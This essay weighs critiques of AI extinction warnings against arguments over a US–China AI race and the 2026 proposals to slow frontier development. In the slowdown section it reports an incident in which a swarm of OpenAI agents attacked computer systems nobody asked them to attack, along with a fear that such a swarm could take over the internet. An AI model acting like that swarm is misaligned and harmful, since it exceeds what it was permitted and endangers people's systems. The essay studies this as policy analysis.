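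Senator Bernie Sanders is an even harder case for the critique. In late April 2026 he hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation". His guests were Max Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders said that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He regretted that no pause had happened and that governments had not negotiated a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. He took the danger as a reason to work with China, which is close to the opposite of the race argument.

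Bender and Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to the event, with the technology policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal. Much of the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), is mockery, but the three also make several arguments. Maréchal objected to the nuclear comparison because nuclear weapons exist, and because nobody talks as if the bombs made the decisions. Hanna criticised Krueger's account of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She said that an agent can only act on critical systems because people have connected it to them, and that Krueger drew attention away from those people.

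Hanna's objection is useful because regulators can control who may connect an agent to a power grid or a benefits office. Bender's objection to a treaty is weaker. She said that nuclear treaties bind governments to limit their own actions, whereas an AI treaty would require them to make promises about private companies. But governments made such a promise in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that private manufacturers were selling at a profit. Her reply to Tegmark doesn't help her case either. He claimed that the smarter species puts the other one in a cage, and she remarked that viruses and bacteria can kill us too. Neither has any intelligence, so her example shows that something can be dangerous without a mind.

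Maréchal had a political explanation for the panel. Sanders distrusts the technology companies, and so do the effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with the money available and has funded much of the work on AI risk. Maréchal thinks progressives are wrong to assume that this shared distrust makes the movement an ally, and that its spending on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks makes the mistake easier to make. Like the companies' profits, this spending may explain why an idea spreads in Washington, but it doesn't show whether the idea is correct.

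Others agree with Sanders. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (November 2026) reported new demands to stop the race after Meta's chief said superintelligence was arriving. One congresswoman asked how many more engineers and scientists at the leading AI companies would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. In 2026, some company leaders also called for a slowdown, though they stood to gain from its terms.

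### Whether extinction stories distract people

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is one of the few parts of the critique that researchers have tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

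The catastrophe headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more than extinction did. So at least over the length of a survey, greater concern about catastrophe doesn't reduce the general public's concern about immediate harms.

Bender and Hanna could reply that they were talking about policymakers, and that the experiments can't settle whether they are right about them. A survey respondent can worry about one thing without worrying less about another, but a Senate committee has limited hearing days and staff, so a day spent on superintelligence is not available for wage theft. Showing someone a headline also can't reproduce the effect of years of meetings with lobbyists, or of a funder paying for a fellow in a senator's office.

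The evidence about legislators gives the distraction claim only modest support. On the podcast, Bender cited Schumer's forums as proof that the Senate already takes extinction seriously, because he devoted one of the nine to it. But the other eight covered other subjects, including jobs, elections and copyright. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Such images are on Bender and Hanna's own list of harms, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on extinction. Sanders himself held a press conference with union leaders a few weeks before his panel. Maréchal attended and was impressed by how well he spoke about AI and labour, apart from a few phrases she considered doomerism.

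### What progress in AI does to the critique

AI Now wrote in 2025 that the mythology around AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models". It endorsed the view that these models cannot create, only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. It also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Separately, 84 percent considered the neural network designs behind large models insufficient to produce AGI.

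AI results in mathematics have since refuted the claim about shallowness. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. A month later the company released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction, which makes it difficult to describe as a remix.

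These results also avoid two of the critics' standard objections. AI Now had complained that companies measured progress with closed-ended questions, for which someone already knows the answer, but nobody knew the answers here. Bender's parlour trick depends on a human reader who imagines a mind behind fluent text, but a computer program checked both proofs, and fluent writing doesn't affect its result. Bender may still be right that the systems don't understand anything as people do, but that would no longer be a reason to expect little from them.

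*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book, had already raised this objection. The reviewer thought that the book described the AI of 2020, and that a system able to invent new proofs is creative enough to matter economically. The reviewer also accuses Bender and Hanna of contradicting themselves by calling AI useless yet expecting it to take people's jobs. That is unfair, because in *Scientific American* they described employers who lay off staff and then rehire them for less money to correct a machine's mistakes, which can happen even when the machine is bad at the work.

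AI progress has weakened the critique of catastrophe warnings most where the critique treats future systems as imaginary. In 2023, rules aimed at models much stronger than GPT-4 could look like a diversion from existing products, but by late 2026 companies were selling such models. Anyone who dismisses the next warnings as advertising now has to explain why this forecast of capability will fail when earlier ones came true.

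An AI system's ability to prove theorems doesn't establish that AI will kill everyone. That conclusion needs further premises about what goals such systems will have and whether people can stop them. The proofs don't refute the survey either, since a system can prove theorems and still be worse than people at much other work. They also don't address the harm to Porcha Woodruff, because one system's skill at mathematical analysis doesn't make a different system better at recognizing faces.

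Whittaker's argument about ownership is stronger if AI is highly capable. If AI were as weak as its harshest critics said, controlling it would be worth less, and the main danger would be that people trusted it too much. But a company that owned AI able to do valuable research in a few days would have something that universities and governments badly wanted. Very few organisations could set 10,000 agents to work on one problem. Releasing models publicly spreads some of this power, but running them at that scale still takes a data centre. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the industry's advocates of openness and of safety are heading for the same future.

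O'Sullivan describes how OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them all, and Altman returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan reads this as proof that talk of saving humanity gives way to the interests of capital when the two conflict. Someone who fears extinction can draw the same conclusion with more alarm, since the board was supposed to be able to stop the company in an emergency.

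At least one critic now makes both arguments together. Émile Torres, who with Timnit Gebru traced the pursuit of AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics, criticizes the existential risk movement. Yet in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) calls the companies' technologies extremely dangerous and objects that the companies are deploying them without the public's consent.

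## Whether there is a race, and whether regulation would lose it

### The case for racing

The most serious defence of racing concerns military power rather than market share. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both argued that the first countries to build AI that could do the work of scientists and engineers might gain a lasting advantage over their rivals.

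Their reasoning depends on speed. AI that can do AI research helps to build a better successor, which then does the research faster. Researchers call a very rapid version of this process an intelligence explosion. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, who oppose racing, explain the idea in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and quote a forecast that, unless countries agree to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". At that rate, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the ordinary pace. Some strategists fear that a country with superintelligent AI could make an enemy's deterrent useless by finding the enemy's nuclear submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence.

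Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer describes it, a group of allied countries would build AI quickly and keep advanced chips away from rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies, and use a superior military to confront those that refused. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. He later started a hedge fund that invests in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

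Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to work on safety, which is his best reply to people who want to slow down. If the United States were a year ahead, it could spend six months making a dangerous system safe and still finish first, but it could not do this if it were level with its rival.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that this plan requires China to do nothing to prevent its own defeat. A government that expects permanent subordination may attack first. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to avoid a much smaller disadvantage. They think such an attack is unlikely while politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction, but more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They also point out that an American monopoly on such power could produce an American dictator.

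Their most damaging objection is that Aschenbrenner assumed the American government would want to give up some of its lead for safety. A lead makes nobody safer unless someone is willing to do that, and people who use the race argument against each new safety rule are refusing to.

Others doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He calls Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", which is fair, though nobody could demonstrate it in advance.

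### What China is aiming at

The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Yi-Ling Liu points out in Transformer. Liu says it is mainly about spreading AI applications through existing industries, to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 does say China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit the country to any of them. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

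Governments don't always publish their aims, so how Beijing uses its computing power is better evidence of its aims than its public statements. A state trying to build AGI by the American method of training ever larger models on ever more chips would probably have to gather its scarce chips in a few places. Liu reports no concerted move to do this.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, though, have all said that they want to build AGI. Liu replies that they invest only a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But companies may also invest less because they lack the means. Export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for them under those conditions. They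 might put more into scale if they had more chips.

The official documents are also consistent with Aschenbrenner's forecast. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI later, so on his view, plans written before then would contain little about it. The documents are good evidence that Beijing is not racing towards AGI now, but weak evidence that it won't start.

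China is close behind in any case. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best downloadable American model was about six months behind them. His comparison leaves out unreleased models from companies on either side.

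A three-month gap is evidence of close competition, but a race in Aschenbrenner's sense also needs a point at which one side wins permanently. Carmakers have competed closely for a century without any of them winning, because a company that falls behind can catch up with its next model. If AI is like that, a country that lost the lead would be worse off for a while but could regain it. It could not do so if another country reached AGI first and that lead proved permanent.

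American officials often speak of a race without believing in this finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a goal about market share. It may justify industrial policy, but because a country can regain market share it has lost, it can't justify the urgency that comes from fearing permanent defeat.

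### What safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports AI safety regulation, accepted the idea of a race for the sake of argument and estimated whether safety rules could make America lose it. He considered laws such as California's SB 53 and based his estimate mainly on the cost of testing models for catastrophic abilities.

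He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed it $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, which made the tests at most a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates would probably ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

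Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one. If safety rules raise training costs by 2 percent, the same money buys a training run about 2 percent smaller, and the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one.

He also thought a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, dividing the American advantage by *r* shortens the lead by log₁₀(*r*) times one to two years. The table applies this formula to his figures, to a cost five times higher, and to his estimate of what would happen if the United States sold China advanced chips freely.

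| Change | American advantage afterwards | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2 percent to training costs | 9.8 to 1 | 3 to 6 days |
| Safety rules add 10 percent | 9.1 to 1 | 15 to 30 days |
| Free sale of advanced chips to China | about 2 to 1 | 8 to 17 months |

Alexander noted that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also favoured selling chips to China. He concluded that they had not come to hold both positions by thinking soberly about the race.

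Raschka's three-month gap is much shorter than the one to two years that Alexander expected. Perhaps Chinese developers learn from American models faster than he allowed, so that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of only three months. In that case, a 2 percent rise in costs would shorten the lead by less than a day. Or the advantage itself may have shrunk, since Washington has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The rules would then shorten the lead by several days out of about ninety. Alexander's conclusion holds under either explanation, but with less room for error. A 10 percent rise in costs could remove as much as a third of a three-month lead, and a rule that kept finished models off the market for three months could eliminate the gap between released models, even if it added nothing to the cost of training.

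Some safety rules might lengthen the US lead over China. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Chinese spies would like to steal those files, and preventing one theft could save more time than the paperwork takes. Location tags on chips would help the government catch smugglers.

Alexander's estimate doesn't cover most of what the AI Now Institute wants. He left out antitrust and privacy law, and he treated AI ethics rules separately from safety rules because he thought the ethics rules might do real damage. His example was a 2024 Colorado law that requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check whether the AI they use for decisions discriminates, and to hear appeals. He argued that China hopes to win by using AI across its economy, and that a law like Colorado's slows the same kind of adoption in the United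 States. He gave no figure for this slowdown and admitted that it would be hard to measure.

An antitrust case would have different effects. Breaking up a large company might leave the resulting companies unable to pay for the biggest training runs, or it might let in new competitors. We can't tell which would happen from a calculation of training costs. So someone could accept all of Alexander's numbers and still use the race argument against AI Now's proposals, though they would need evidence about those particular rules.

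### How belief can create a race

These calculations hold China's effort fixed, but how hard China tries may depend on what it thinks the United States is doing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles and aircraft, so each side can easily assume the worst about the other. They don't think China is obviously racing, at least in public, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

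An example shows how this can happen between two governments that would both prefer not to race. Suppose each can race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2. A government that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* can expect 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better only if *q* is greater than two-thirds. The same two governments, with the same aims, will therefore hold back if they trust each other and race if they don't.

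If racing alone is worth 5, the result changes, because racing is then better whatever the other side does, and no change in rhetoric would help. Aschenbrenner's picture of lasting dominance resembles this second case. Rendall and his co-authors think that a country that rushed to superintelligence might lose control of it, which would make winning alone worth less than it seems. The dispute about whether talk of a race is dangerous therefore depends partly on how safe superintelligence would be for the winner.

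Talk of a race can also produce its own evidence. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Shuxian Liu and Widder, 2026) examines how people discussed R1, the model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. It compares US government texts, Chinese state media, and posts by users of Reddit and of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed with reduced performance so that it could sell them in China under the export controls.

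American officials took DeepSeek's success as a sign that export controls leaked and needed tightening. The state news agency Xinhua took it as a sign that the controls had failed and that sanctions only force Chinese companies to innovate. Engineers on Zhihu cheered the model but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software, and Reddit users were interested in Nvidia's share price. Shuxian Liu and Widder describe a cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people then cite the spending and restrictions as proof of the race. Similarly, American officials argued for building data centres faster even though DeepSeek's R1 model had needed far less computing power than they expected.

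The comparison shows that officials in both countries could fit the same event into stories they already believed. It doesn't support Liu and Widder's stronger claim that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Officials in a real race would also talk this way and build data centres. Showing that talk caused the competition would require evidence that one side changed course because of what the other said.

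One person's account suggests that the race argument works against regulation in China, as its critics say it does in Washington. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there told her the plan made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

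### The slowdown debate of 2026

In the second half of 2026, some of the companies that had warned most about China asked for restraint. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, noted that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development.

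In mid-September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

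He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with an employee's access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research without halting development or giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

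Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, and *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported a mixed reception from policymakers. President Trump replied "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Leavy agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). So did Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, who told a conference in San Francisco "Run as fast as you can" (*Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, Slashdot, 2026).

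These events don't fit the simple claim that race talk serves AI companies. Several leading developers asked for limits, and the government used the race argument against them. Huang's position does fit, since Nvidia profits from new data centres. The president's reply suggests that officials who have accepted the race argument will keep making it when companies stop asking them to. Officials who had believed it all along would be expected to do the same.

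Amodei had not given up the race himself, writing that if Anthropic and others didn't build the technology, authoritarian powers might end up with it. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused him of agitating for an AI Cold War. China also called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Amodei accepted some restraint, but in a second essay on 30 November he rejected a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

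In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that limit is too tight. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. Contrary to the race argument, he concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China because its lead is short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that America is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

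After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States announced an official dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should stay "always under human control". Trump was still talking about winning, so belief in a race evidently doesn't rule out negotiation. It is too early to say whether the talks will restrain either country.

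### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

The AI Now Institute did not support the companies' plan. Amba Kak, its co-executive director, had joined a panel in Washington on 11 September, just before Amodei's essay appeared. Justin Hendrix moderated the panel and published the transcript in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). He asked the panellists to put China "out of our minds" for a moment and say what Congress should do. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations cited a data centre in Memphis. She said that rules to protect its neighbours already existed, but officials had cut the permitting process short in the rush to support AI.

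AI Now made similar arguments that autumn. On 19 October it co-hosted a People's AI Assembly in New York, where Mayor Zohran Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI was not inevitable. The institute's *Press* page summarises what its staff told journalists. Kate Brennan shifted a *New York Times* discussion of AI rules from "abstract risk" to existing harms. Boyan Milanov blamed AI's rogue behaviour on companies that had failed to take standard security precautions. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from extinction claims she considered unsubstantiated. Whittaker also remained sceptical of such claims.

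Other critics asked who would gain from a slowdown. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported the worry that a slowdown would consolidate the power of the leading laboratories just as many others were trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and said that nothing about the technology's future is inevitable. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public, and he doubted that the industry should police itself.

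Whether a slowdown would entrench the leaders depends on which companies it slows. If every company has to improve more slowly, their order stays the same and the company in front benefits. If the limit applies only to the most advanced models, the companies behind, including the Chinese ones, can catch up. That would hurt the leaders and make the race argument stronger.

If critics call companies self-serving both when they ask for speed and when they ask for restraint, nothing a company asks for could count as evidence against the critics' view. Critics can avoid this problem by looking at what companies give up, where the record is mixed. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to assess it, though the company said that pooled or government money would be better. In *AI labs sought control over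 what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments.
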